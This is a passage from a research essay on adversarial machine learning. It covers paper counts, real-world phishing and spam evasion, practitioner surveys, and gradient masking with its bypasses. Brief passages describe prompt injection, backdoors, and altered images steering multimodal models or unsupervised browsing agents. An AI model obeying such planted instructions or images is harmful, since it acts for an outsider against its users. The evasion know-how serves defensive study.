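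Academics' lack of access to real systems may also have contributed. Koch and colleagues note that some datasets require privileged material that only a few institutions have, such as medical records or self-driving car logs. Zhang argues that academics can often show that a system is vulnerable, but securing it may require changes to production systems that only a company can make. Companies also have little reason to publish their defences. An academic might therefore work on CIFAR-10 because nothing more realistic is available, regardless of the career rewards.

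Giving researchers access to real systems would help distinguish the access explanation from the incentives explanation. If lack of access were the main obstacle, researchers would start studying those systems once they could, even if conferences and hiring committees changed nothing. But some alternatives to small perturbations never required special access. The contest to tell birds from bicycles supplied its own images and code, yet it seems to have stalled. Gilmer and colleagues' attack with random lines needed only the MNIST digits. Lack of access therefore explains the shortage of work on deployed filters and malware detectors better than it explains the shortage of work on visible changes to images.

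The move to language models is harder to explain by ease of measurement. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that research on adversarial machine learning has shifted towards these models, where the problems are less clearly defined. If researchers had cared most about a clean equation and a reliable score, they should have been reluctant to follow. Some presumably moved because they thought language models mattered more. But a prominent new subject also brings attention, and anyone can type a prompt into a public chatbot. Incentives can still explain the move if researchers had stayed with small perturbations because no other topic offered comparable rewards. In that case, most of them should have moved when language models became prominent, and few soon after the critics published their argument in 2018.

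## How much of the research stayed on small perturbations

Researchers published far more papers on attacks against machine learning after 2018 than before, so the critics did not stop this research. It is harder to say how many of those papers kept perturbations within a norm limit, because the available counts cover a wider range of research.

### The counts

The early totals differ by a factor of two. In 2019 Goodfellow spoke of more than 2,000 papers, while a reading guide by Carlini (2018), last updated in November 2019, linked to an unfiltered list of more than 1,000. In a February 2021 conference talk, *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, Anderson (2021), then at Microsoft, put the output of the previous six years at more than 2,300. That figure covers adversarial machine learning as a whole, and the talk's abstract gives no counting method.

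Carlini's list became the usual reference. In October 2023 Mangal and colleagues cited it for what they called a conservative estimate, that the number of papers on adversarial examples on arXiv, a public repository where researchers often post papers before a journal or conference accepts them, would probably pass 8,000 by 2024. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini spoke of "almost 10,000 papers" and, later in the talk, of over nine thousand. The talk seems to date from 2024, since Carlini refers to the four years since AutoAttack appeared in 2020.

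The list had 13,697 entries when its updates stopped in September 2025. Waseda University's *New pages* then announced a continuation that updates weekly from arXiv. By 1 September 2026, Waseda University had added 2,806 papers, bringing the combined total to 16,503.

| Period | Papers | Papers per month | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six years to February 2021 | 2,300 | 32 | Anderson's total |
| November 2019 to end of 2023 | 6,000–7,000 | 120–145 | Early totals and the forecast of 8,000 |
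| January 2024 to mid-September 2025 | 3,700–5,700 | 180–280 | Carlini's list, from a rounded starting point |
| Mid-September 2025 to 1 September 2026 | 2,806 | 243 | Waseda's continuation |

The ranges reflect uncertainty about the starting points. For 2019, the calculation uses both Carlini's 1,000 and Goodfellow's 2,000. For January 2024, it uses both the forecast of 8,000 and the "almost 10,000" that Carlini mentioned at some point that year.

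These rates are not strictly comparable. Anderson's average includes years when hardly anyone worked on the subject, so the rate in early 2021 must have been well above 32 a month. Anderson may also have defined the field differently from Carlini, and Waseda's continuation selects papers automatically and may accept more or fewer than the original list did. But the increase from the late 2010s to the mid-2020s is too large for these differences to explain easily. It is unclear whether the rate was still rising in 2026, because 243 falls within the range for the preceding period. The continuation lists 220 papers for July 2026 and 226 for August, slightly below its earlier average of about 248 a month, but two summer months are weak evidence of a decline.

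### How the continuation selects papers

Waseda's program scores each new paper with a text classifier. The classifier gives a word a higher value if it is common in that paper but rare in others. It then multiplies each word's value by a weight learned from Carlini's 13,697 entries, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the paper belongs on the list. The program includes every paper that scores at least 40%.

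The classifier has an AUC of 0.998 on papers held back from training, which means it scores a randomly chosen listed paper above a randomly chosen unlisted one 99.8% of the time. Even a classifier this accurate could add many unrelated papers, because they vastly outnumber the relevant ones. Researchers posted an average of about 6,100 papers a month in computer science and statistics between 2018 and September 2023. If the classifier wrongly accepted 1% of that many papers, it would add 61 a month, a quarter of the continuation's monthly average.

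The count also depends on the threshold. Of the 226 papers for August 2026, 55 scored between 40% and 49%, so by the classifier's estimate they probably did not belong. A 50% threshold would have reduced the month's total to 171.

### What the papers are about

The August titles cover many kinds of attack. Some, such as *RL-FAT: Reinforcement Learning for Fair Adversarial Training*, seem to continue the older work on adversarial training. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* appears to take up the question that Gorton and Lewis studied in 2025. Others are closer to what the critics wanted, including a paper on evading malware detectors and one on clothing that hides its wearer from person-detection software.

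Many of the remaining titles concern language models. Some are about jailbreaks and others about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that a model will read. The list also includes papers on poisoning, where the attacker corrupts the training data, and backdoors, where a model behaves normally until its input contains a secret trigger. None of these requires a small change to an image. A few papers seem to belong to other subjects, such as one on Spectre, a security flaw in computer processors, and one on whether self-play improves legal reasoning.

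The total of 2,806 therefore overstates the amount of norm-bounded work, probably by a lot. A higher threshold would not fix this, because the score measures how much a paper's wording resembles Carlini's list, which was itself broad. The 40 August papers that scored 90% or more include work on backdoors, poisoning and model theft, while a paper on randomised smoothing, one of the main methods for certified robustness, scored only 41%.

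Titles cannot establish the true share either. An attack on a robot that follows spoken instructions may change each pixel of its camera image by at most 8/255, or it may use a printed sign, and the title often doesn't specify which. A paper on a new kind of model may still study small perturbations, and a paper with "adversarial" in its title may not limit the size of the perturbation at all. One August title describes an attack as "unrestricted", but most titles are less specific.

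Measuring the share of papers that stayed on small perturbations would require reading their experiments. A random sample of 200 papers from each year would give that year's share to within about 7 percentage points. For 2018 to 2025, that would mean reading 1,600 papers. This is manageable, since Zhang classified 1,162 papers as attacks or defences, though mostly from their titles and from how other papers described them.

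Zhang's categories do not separate norm-bounded papers from the rest. In *Adversarial for Good?*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021) came somewhat closer. They searched the titles of all 1,918 papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2020 for words such as "robust" and "attack", then inspected the 154 candidates by hand. They kept 91 papers on adversarial examples, poisoning, model theft and defences against them, or 4.7% of those accepted. If the title search missed few papers, norm-bounded work made up less than 5% of the accepted papers.

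To study the researchers' values, Albert and colleagues coded the broader impact statements in NeurIPS papers. Of the 88 papers with such a statement, 62 treated robustness as good in itself, regardless of what the system was for. Only 36 mentioned a specific use for the work, most often self-driving cars or healthcare. This is some evidence that many researchers sincerely believed in robustness as a goal, two years after critics had asked them to name a real system and its attacker. But NeurIPS required the statements, and 58 of the 88 mainly repeated the paper's conclusions, so they are a poor guide to why anyone chose the problem.

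The evidence that norm limits dominated the field is mainly the judgement of people who work on them. In 2020, Croce and colleagues called lp perturbations the most widely studied threat models. They also listed alternatives already under development, such as limits on rotations, changes of colour, and changes to a neural network's internal representation of an image, so researchers who stayed with the lp norms had other mathematical problems to choose from.

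### The share of all research

The number of papers on adversarial examples can grow even as their share of all research shrinks. For *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research*, Movva, Balachandar and colleagues (2023) collected all 418,000 papers posted to arXiv's computer science and statistics sections between January 2018 and 7 September 2023, an average of 6,100 a month. Over roughly the same years, the literature on adversarial examples grew by 120 to 145 papers a month, or about 2% of that output.

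At 243 papers a month, the share would still be about 2% if total output had doubled to 12,000. If output has more than doubled, the share has fallen, even though the number of papers has risen. The percentages also depend on how broadly the field is defined. Computer science includes databases, networks and much else, which is one reason the 2% is lower than the 4.7% at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Both figures include the poisoning and language-model papers, so neither is an estimate for small perturbations alone.

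### Two norm-bounded papers from 2026

Papers that stay within the standard problem of small perturbations are easy to find in 2026, and some discuss its limitations. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues write that reliably measuring robustness to such perturbations is "critical for deployment". They criticize RobustBench for ranking models at a single perturbation budget, because a different budget can reverse the order. Suppose that model A has 60% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 20% at 16/255, while model B has 55% and 35%. A ranks first at 8/255, although B is much better against an attacker with twice the budget.

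They propose to measure robust accuracy over a range of budgets in each of the l0, l1, l2 and l∞ norms. For every image, a set of attacks searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and the results form a curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size. To rank the models, they take the best accuracy that any model achieves at each size and measure how far each model's curve falls below it. Biggio and Roli, who had recommended such curves in 2017, are among the paper's eight authors. The paper corrects a weakness of the benchmark, but a deployed model may face an attacker who uses stickers or random lines, which a curve over norm budgets does not cover.

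Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, give a more modest reason for limiting the lp norm of perturbations, which is that this convention makes comparisons between attacks and models reproducible. They acknowledge that closeness in an lp norm is not the same as looking alike to the human eye, and that others have questioned its use as a model of security.

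They study the l1 norm, the total size of all the changes. With an l1 budget of 4, an attacker can move four colour values across their whole range, or spread the same total over all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. Attacks tend to concentrate the change on a few values. Shirian and colleagues also capped the change to any single value. With a cap of 16/255, for example, the attacker has to spread a total of 4 over at least 64 values.

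They ran three attacks on six combinations of images and ordinarily trained models. In all 18 cases, the attack kept at least 95% of its original success rate under a cap of 32/255 or lower, and the median was 97%. The largest change to any one value typically fell by 80%. Results were less consistent for models trained to resist attacks. The experiment shows that l1 attacks mostly don't need the conspicuous pixels they produce, which is useful when comparing attacks. This finding does not depend on any claim about real attackers, and the critics of 2018 had exempted work of this kind from their argument.

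Two of the three authors describe themselves as independent researchers, so a PhD deadline is unlikely to be why they chose the topic. Public images, models and code would still have made the topic easier to work on from outside a university.

These two papers show that work on norm-bounded perturbations continued and that researchers still justified it on the same two grounds as its earlier defenders, as preparation for real deployment and as a basis for careful measurement. Two papers are too few to show which justification is more common.

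### Language models as a test

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave researchers a prominent new subject. The main explanations for why they had been working on small perturbations imply different responses to it, so if researchers were free to switch, what they did next should reveal something about their reasons.

| Explanation | Established authors | Newcomers | Papers on small perturbations | Share of all papers |
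|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers believe in the problem | Mostly stay | Some still choose it | Steady | Falls slowly as other topics grow |
| Careers reward staying | Move once language models offer better rewards, often after a delay | Start on language models | Level off, then fall | Falls quickly |
| The whole field is growing | No unusual movement | Join every topic | Rise | Roughly constant |

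Career rewards and a lack of access to real systems would produce much the same pattern, because language models became easy to attack and fashionable to study at the same time. Even perfect data on the shift therefore cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

The best available data cover newcomers to language models. Movva and colleagues searched their collection for terms such as "language model" and "ChatGPT", found 16,979 papers, and checked whether each paper's first and last authors had previously co-written a paper on language processing. The share of first authors who had not rose from 41% in 2022 to 50% in 2023. Among last authors, who are usually the senior researchers on a paper, it rose from 29% to 39%. Of the 2,746 first authors who were new to language processing in 2023, 57% had already published in another field.

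About half of the newcomers' earlier papers were in computer vision and machine learning, where one would expect to find people who had worked on small perturbations. The newcomers had also published more on security than experienced language researchers had, and they now wrote about topics including privacy and adversarial risks. Movva and colleagues did not identify which newcomers had worked on adversarial examples, so the number is unknown.

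The speed of this movement is evidence against a strong form of the inertia argument, in which the effort of learning a new area keeps most researchers in their current one. Thousands of people, including senior researchers, wrote about an unfamiliar subject within months. Academics moved at least as quickly as companies. The ratio of academic to industry papers on language models rose from 2.3 before 2023 to 3.3 in 2023, though partly because large technology companies published a smaller share of the papers.

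But researchers who publish a first paper on language models may not have left their earlier topic. Movva and colleagues found that newcomers often applied language models within their home fields. A vision researcher who wrote one paper on ChatGPT and three on adversarial training in the same year would still count as a newcomer to language models. Moving to language models could also be easier than other changes of topic, since it takes little training to start experimenting with a chatbot.

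Language models clearly took share from other research topics. They were the subject of 12% of computer science and statistics papers in mid-2023, according to Movva and colleagues, and of over 30% of arXiv papers by late 2024, according to *LLLMs* (2025), a survey that used a language model to classify papers. The two studies used different methods and may not cover the same sections of arXiv. If their figures are comparable, the share left for all other topics fell from 88% to less than 70%. A topic that kept a constant share of the remaining papers would have lost about a fifth of its share of all papers. Work on small perturbations probably lost share too, but that alone would not show that its researchers were unusually willing to leave.

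Absolute numbers of papers would be more informative, because they should stay steady if researchers continued out of belief in the problem and eventually decline if they continued for career rewards. Zhang's chart of attack and defence papers shows a decline after 2022. Zhang drew the papers from review articles, which take time to write and so cite few recent papers, and considers this delay a more plausible cause of the decline than a real slowdown.

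*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of attacks on models that use tables of data, such as financial records, offers weak evidence of a shift. It reports that publications rose from 2018 to 2021 and then levelled off, and suggests that interest in large general-purpose models may have contributed. But the review covers only 53 publications, and the levelling off began about a year before ChatGPT appeared.

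There is even less evidence about established authors. Biggio and Roli were studying attacks on spam and malware detectors before the image work began, and they were still publishing on norm-bounded attacks in July 2026. Both were senior and secure enough to have moved to other work if career rewards had been their main reason to stay. But two people are too few to generalize from, and one co-written paper does not show what else they worked on.

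Waseda's list offers some evidence that research on small perturbations may have declined. The field's total output looks roughly level since 2024, at about 180 to 280 papers a month, and by August 2026 a substantial part of it concerned language models and the software agents built on them. If that part has grown since 2024 while the total has not, the number of papers on other subjects must have fallen, and the drop was probably in papers on small perturbations. This inference depends on how many language-model papers Carlini's list already contained in 2024. It contained some, because the classifier trained on that list includes them.

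## What attackers and practitioners do in practice

The objection to so many papers studying only small perturbations rests partly on the premise that real attackers do not limit themselves to them. Gilmer and colleagues supported this premise mainly by reasoning about what a sensible attacker would do. Two years later, *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) reported that it was still unclear how the standard threat model applied to deployed systems. Since then, a few companies have let researchers examine real attacks, and practitioners, the people who build and run machine-learning systems, have answered surveys about how much access outsiders have to those systems.

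Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) collected much of this evidence in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. Four of the six authors worked at technology or security companies, which helped them get data that academics rarely see. The title's claim about gradients is separate from the critics' premise about the size of perturbations, since an attacker could find a tiny change by trial and error or use gradients to design a large sticker. The evidence bears on both claims but is stronger on size.

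### How Facebook filters spam

Research on spam often assumes a single classifier that reads a post and either blocks it or lets it through. The spammer sees the result, adjusts the post and tries again. As Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, Facebook checks four things in turn:

1. Whether a script or bot is performing the action.
2. Whether the account obtained its access legitimately, or is fake or stolen.
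3. Whether the account behaves like a normal user's, for example in how fast it acts.
4. Whether the content itself breaks the rules.

The image and text classifiers that researchers usually attack matter most in the last check. A spammer who submits hundreds of variants to find one that works will probably fail the first check. Facebook may respond to a suspicious post by removing it, banning the account, showing a CAPTCHA or waiting, so the spammer often can't tell which check caught the post.

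This description covers the defence and gives no figures on attacks. It is persuasive about spammers, who need to post in volume. Someone who posts a single forbidden picture from an ordinary account would easily pass the first three checks and face only the content classifier. That is closer to the situation in research papers, but even then the person would have no obvious reason to make the change to the picture invisible.

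### One hundred phishing pages

In the slides for their talk, Apruzzese and colleagues say they searched the AI Incident Database and found no evidence of a real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. The database, a public collection of reports of AI failures, held more than 1,600 reports in August 2022. A search for "evasion" returned 2 reports, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned 6. The researchers then looked at phishing pages, which imitate a trusted company's website to steal passwords or payment details.

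They then asked a security company for data from its commercial phishing detector, which uses several image classifiers to analyse screenshots of web pages. The company's analysts check the pages that leave the detector uncertain. In July 2022, 9,174 of these pages imitated one of the 40 most targeted websites. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of them until they found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The others seemed to have confused the detector for ordinary reasons, such as a new logo missing from its training data.

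| Tactic | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurry logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images | 10 |
| Background patterns | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages used several tactics. Anyone who looks for these changes can see nearly all of them, and phishers have used some of them against text-recognition software for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that the phishers probably had not computed gradients, since simpler methods worked.

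The table is direct evidence that phishers use visible tricks, but much weaker evidence that they never use small, optimised changes. The researchers chose the pages by looking at screenshots, which is a poor way to find a change designed to be invisible. They also saw only pages that the detector was uncertain about. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial detector of this kind, which treats a page with a low enough phishing score as benign and does not send it to an analyst. Biggio and Roli had argued that a sensible attacker would aim for a confident error, and a page that achieved one would not have been among those the researchers saw.

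### A contest to disguise web pages

The third case study concerns a 2021 competition run by security practitioners. Contestants received ten phishing pages and could change the HTML, as long as each page still looked the same in a browser. They had to get each page's phishing probability below 0.1 on seven detectors whose workings they could not see. Four teams succeeded with every page on every detector.

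| Place | Queries to the detectors | Day of last submission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | 42 |
| 2 | 343 | 41 |
| 3 | 608 | 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | 42 |

Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by the number of queries, and the contest used this measure to rank teams with equal scores. The third-placed contestant, who worked alone, used 608 queries and finished in 12 days, while the two winners, both scientists at the security company Kaspersky, used 320 queries and finished in 42 days. A real attacker might well prefer the faster attack, although the dates do not show how many hours anyone worked, and the winners knew from the public leaderboard how many queries they had to beat. Both entries relied on knowledge of web pages instead of gradients.

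The contest also shows that a change can be imperceptible without being small. The visitor must see the same page, so the attacker has a reason to hide the change. But the attacker can rewrite as much of the hidden code as necessary, and a limit on pixel differences would not restrict how much.

### What security researchers had been testing

Apruzzese and colleagues compared these cases with the research at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of 1,549 papers, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Just over half of the 88 studied evasion, in which an attacker alters an input to fool a trained model, and 63% used images. Only 5% considered malware, phishing or intrusion detection, and 20% experimented on a real system. While 27% did not mention cost, only three papers gave it in dollars, and none of the cost measurements included people's time.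 One would expect more attention to real attackers at security conferences than at machine-learning conferences.

They made four recommendations:

- Threat models should state what the attacker knows and can do with respect to every component of a system, including those that don't use machine learning.
- They should also estimate the costs to both attacker and defender.
- Companies and academics should work together, for example through bug bounties or published outlines of how real systems work.
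- Researchers should release their code, and others should treat the mistakes they find in it as something to learn from.

Apruzzese and colleagues consider it appropriate for researchers to assume an attacker with perfect knowledge, and reasonable for companies to deal with more common threats first.

Their appendix reproduces a Twitter exchange from July 2022 that shows how the two groups differ. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, asked why the company should prioritise adversarial examples when its detectors already missed many attacks that were more common. Berlin thought that finding the adversarial change was easier than building a tool that produced varied attacks without a recognisable signature, and bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if someone used them at scale. Biggio, a leading researcher on norm-bounded attacks, replied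 that using optimisation to search over realistic changes to program files could still reveal blind spots and force attackers to put in more effort, but agreed that lp norms were "not that useful" for malware.

### How much access outsiders have

A white-box attack requires the model's weights. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 to find out how often outsiders could get them. The researchers first listed what an attacker would need for each of the six most studied attacks: evasion, poisoning, backdoors, copying a model, working out whether a particular record was in its training data, and inferring sensitive attributes of that data. They then asked whether a third party could access the training data, weights, inputs and outputs of a system the respondent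 worked on.

Each of the six attacks was possible against some of the systems. For evasion, 4.1% of respondents, or about 11 people, gave third parties the access that a white-box attack needs. A larger share, 34.6%, gave enough access for an attack in which the attacker can submit inputs but not see the weights. A quarter of respondents gave third parties no access. Respondents' knowledge of AI security made no difference to how much access they allowed.

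Attackers who lack a model's weights usually need to query it many times. Grosse and colleagues compared practitioners' query limits with the number of queries that the attacks in 11 research papers needed.

| Queries allowed | Practitioners | Papers whose attack needs this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
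| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Most of the attacks needed 100 to 1,000 queries, but few practitioners set their limit in that range. Grosse and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers are too generous to the attacker. The mismatch is smaller than it looks, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on systems with higher limits, and at least 24% of respondents allowed 1,000 or more.

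The 4.1% figure probably understates the risk of gradient-based attacks. An attacker can compute gradients on a substitute model, and the resulting attack may also work on the target. In the survey, 48.1% of respondents had built on third-party models, which may be good substitutes if they are public. The survey also gives each respondent's project equal weight, whether it is an internal tool or a service with millions of users. It measures only access, not whether an attacker would have any reason to keep a change small.

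### Whether the altered pages fool people

A phishing page has to get past the detector and then deceive the visitor, so its chance of success is

(chance of evading the detector) × (chance that the visitor then believes the page).

An alteration that helps a phishing page evade a detector may make the page less likely to deceive people. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people real phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector's strict threshold, without telling them that the study was about phishing. Some pages deceived almost everyone, including people with expertise in computing, while most participants easily recognised others as phishing.

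In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) added a comparison with ordinary phishing pages. They built their own detector, which caught 98% of phishing pages and wrongly flagged 4% of legitimate ones. They then evaded it by adding small images at the bottom of the page, adding typos, making the password visible as the user typed it, or changing the background. One group of 235 people judged a mixture of legitimate and ordinary phishing pages. Another 235 judged legitimate pages, pages the researchers had altered, and some of the 100 pages that Apruzzese and colleagues had collected. Both groups knew they were looking for phishing, so they were probably more alert than people usually are.

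Three of the four alterations deceived people about as well as ordinary phishing pages did. People noticed the fourth, typos, more often. They tended to overlook a new background, even though it changes far more of the picture and would normally be the larger change by l0 or l2 distance. Either norm would therefore rank the two in the wrong order for a phisher who wanted to avoid suspicion.

The real evasive pages were easier to spot than ordinary phishing pages. But Apruzzese and colleagues had picked them because something about them looked like deliberate evasion, so it is unsurprising that other people noticed it too. The pages are therefore weak evidence that evasion makes phishing less credible, or that phishers would benefit from subtler changes if these were easy to make. Yuan and colleagues' laboratory pages are better evidence, and they suggest that a phisher can often make large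 visible changes without losing much credibility.

### The cheapest way past a phishing detector

Norms also don't measure how much effort a change takes. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, using a public dataset of 11,055 websites. Each website has 30 features, such as its security certificate and the age of its domain, each with the value −1 (suspicious), 0 (neutral) or 1 (legitimate).

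They scored every change by the effort it requires, with one unit standing for something a phisher could do within a day. Moving the certificate feature from −1 to 1 takes 2 units because free certificates are easy to obtain, whereas moving the domain's age from −1 to 1 takes 8 because it requires weeks or months. Under any lp norm, these two changes are the same size.

A search program then found the lowest-cost set of changes that would make the classifier classify each detected phishing site as legitimate. The median cost was 2 for all four types of classifier tested, from logistic regression to large collections of decision trees. Depending on the classifier, 82% to 96% of the changes involved just three features.

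Allagan and colleagues explain the similar results with a bound. If one change of cost c lets at least half of the detected sites evade detection, the median cost of evasion cannot exceed c, whatever classifier the defender uses. To raise that limit, the defender would have to remove the features that can be changed at low cost or make them harder to fake. Removing them helped only when no low-cost change was left. A set of eight features that relied mostly on infrastructure still included the certificate, and the median cost of evasion was still 2.

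The attacks were simulated and the researchers chose their costs, so the results do not show what phishers spend. But the ordering of the costs is plausible, and the results did not depend much on the exact numbers. The results support the view that a defender of this kind of system should first ask which features an attacker can change easily. Making a classifier robust to every change of a given lp size would put effort into blocking changes that phishers have little reason to make.

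### Managing the risk without a robust model

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Edward Raff, Michel Benaroch and Andrew Farris argue that most companies should keep their ordinary models and reduce the risk of attacks in other ways, because robust models cost more to train and make more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

Suppose an ordinary model is 95% accurate when not attacked, attackers send 1% of its inputs, and every attack succeeds. Suppose also that a robust model is equally accurate with and without attacks, and that all errors are equally harmful. The robust model is then worth using only if it is at least 94.05% accurate, so it can be at most 0.95 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary model is without attacks.

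The result changes a great deal if successful attacks cost more than ordinary mistakes. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that come from attackers, and k the cost of an error under attack divided by the cost of an ordinary error. From the same assumptions, the largest acceptable loss of accuracy is

k × p × A / (1 − p + k × p).

The robust model can lose 8.7 points with k = 10 and 48 points with k = 100. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudulent borrower moves the money abroad. The calculation therefore doesn't always favour ordinary models. But it assumes a far better robust model than the network of Mądry and colleagues, which misclassified more than half of the CIFAR-10 images under attack.

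They also put the extra computing for robust training at 100 to more than 1,000 times the usual amount. That seems high for standard adversarial training. Training against a seven-step PGD attack takes about eight gradient computations per update instead of one, although larger networks and longer training require more computation.

Much of their case depends on how likely an attack is. They judge white-box evasion impractical for most attackers, who would have easier options. Someone able to alter a hospital scan undetected, for example, could more easily alter the patient's record. But they consider evasion realistic for attackers with partial or minimal knowledge, and say a robust model would be an important defence in such cases. About a third of systems are open to such an attacker, by Grosse and colleagues' figures. Whether those systems need robust models depends on how well the alternatives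 work.

Several of the alternatives make attacks slower or riskier:

- Requiring a credit card or an access key before someone can use the model.
- Adding hand-written rules that an attacker must also satisfy.
- Retraining regularly, so that an attack prepared against the old model may stop working.
- Checking a random sample of predictions by hand to estimate how common attacks are.

Sampling can rule out frequent attacks but not rare ones. If reviewers check 300 random predictions and find no attacks, they can be about 95% confident that attacks make up less than 1% of inputs, assuming they would recognise an attack. With k = 100, a rate just below 1% could still justify a robust model. Some of the other measures work only if the operator controls who uses the system; an email provider, for example, cannot ask every sender for a credit card.

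Raff and colleagues tested their advice on eight published cases and found two situations where robust models seemed most useful. In one, theft or carelessness has already exposed the model or its data. In the other, the company ships the model to users, who can take it apart. For example, researchers examined a copy of the antivirus product Cylance and found that adding certain harmless text to a malicious file made the product accept it. Raff and colleagues consider robust machine learning one of the few workable remedies in that situation. But the attack adds content to a file, much like good-word attacks on spam filters, and a small lp budget does not describe such a change, so the example supports research on robust models but not the standard limit on perturbation size.

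### Where an imperceptible change would matter

The best counterexamples to the critics' argument are cases where someone has a good reason to hide a change to an image. The arguments below are about what such a person would want and are not evidence of how often anyone hides such changes.

An artist may alter a painting before posting it online so that an image generator trained on it learns the style badly. The artist is the "attacker" here and wants viewers to see the painting as intended, so invisibility is valuable in itself. This makes the case one of the closest matches to the standard problem. However, the limit is how much loss of quality the artist will accept, which an lp norm measures poorly. Some artists might accept a visible texture in exchange for better protection. The alteration must also work against models the artist has never seen and survive resizing, compression and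 deliberate attempts to remove it.

Someone who wants to pass off an AI-generated picture as a photograph needs to fool both a detector and the people who see the picture. Viewers never see the unaltered version, so the altered one only has to look like a plausible photograph. A small perturbation is a convenient way to fool the detector because it leaves the picture's quality intact, but the person can also crop or compress the picture, or generate many versions and use one that the detector misses.

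Multimodal models accept images as well as text, so an altered image could influence what they write or do. An attacker who is also the user has no reason to limit the change, because nobody else needs to see the image. An invisible change is more useful to an outsider who publishes an image that other people will look at and later give to a model, because it helps the attacker avoid discovery. Models with public weights also make a white-box attack possible. But the outsider usually chooses the image and can start from one in which a larger change looks natural. If a software agent browses the web unsupervised, there may be no viewer to hide the change from.

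In each of these settings, robustness to small perturbations would block one useful method of attack, so the standard problem has more practical relevance than the critics allowed in 2018. But this robustness would be enough only if the attacker had to start from a fixed original image and had no other way to reach the goal.

### What the record could miss

Apruzzese and colleagues did not claim to have proved the title of their paper, "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". They wrote that the only way to be certain an attacker had used gradients would be to ask the attacker. In their slides, their answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)". On a poster, they called for forensic methods that could identify adversarial examples after an attack.

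Later papers repeat the point that real attackers may not use gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) acknowledges that an attacker might try random changes and keep the best ones instead of computing gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and others for the statement that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detection system. It adds that outsiders normally can't see such a system's gradients or query it. These papers rely on earlier researchers for what attackers do, so they should not count as independent observations.

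Attacks that use small perturbations could go unrecorded for several reasons. A successful one may look like an ordinary error, and the victim may never investigate. Companies and attackers both have reasons to keep a successful attack private. Incident databases can identify these attacks only if somebody recognises the cause. These factors bias the record towards crude attacks, which are easier to notice and explain.

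The size of the bias is hard to estimate. Even if the two researchers could have recognised every optimised page and had found none among their 100, the true share among similar pages could have been as high as 3%. The sample provides no evidence about pages that the detector confidently accepted.

Underreporting does not account for the tactics that have been observed, though. In 2022, phishers were using blurred logos and missing company names against a commercial detector, and some of their pages deceived people as well. This is good evidence that many attackers neither need nor observe a small limit on the size of a change. The evidence that attackers avoid optimisation is weaker and may become outdated sooner, because their choice depends partly on the cost of building the tools. Berlin argued in 2022 that this engineering was the expensive part, and AI systems that write software have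 since made it cheaper. Cheaper tools could lead more attackers to use optimisation, but would not give them a reason to keep their changes small.

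## Progress on the benchmark and the record of broken defences

Even if few real attackers limit themselves to small perturbations, researchers could still have solved the problem as they defined it. They have made progress, raising the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from about 46% in 2017 to about 74% in 2024. Over the same years, other researchers showed that more than thirty published defences were weaker than reported, often for the same reason.

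### How a defence can hide its errors

Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack used, so a failed attack may mean that the model is robust or that the attack was weak.

An attack can fail because the defence has made the gradient useless. The earlier linear classifier has 3,072 inputs and weights of 0.01 or −0.01, and it gives a cat picture a score of +0.5. Suppose its developer adds a step that rounds every input to one of eight evenly spaced levels. Slightly changing a pixel now almost never affects the rounded value, so the gradient is zero, PGD has no direction to follow, and the classifier looks perfectly robust.

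The rounding actually gives almost no protection. The levels are 1/7 apart, or about 36/255. If pixel values are spread evenly, a change of 8/255 in the harmful direction pushes about 22% of them to the next level, and each of these moves by a full 1/7. The score therefore falls by about

3,072 × 0.22 × 0.01 × 1/7 ≈ 0.97,

practically the same as without rounding, and the classifier answers "dog". This is gradient masking: the errors remain, but the gradient no longer leads an attacker to them.

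*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence's design can obscure the gradients that many attacks rely on, and a way around each.

| What spoils the gradient | How an attacker gets round it |
|---|---|
| A step with no useful gradient, such as rounding | Run the step as usual, but compute the gradient as if a smooth approximation had replaced it (a technique called BPDA) |
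| Random changes to the input or the network | Average the gradient over many random draws |
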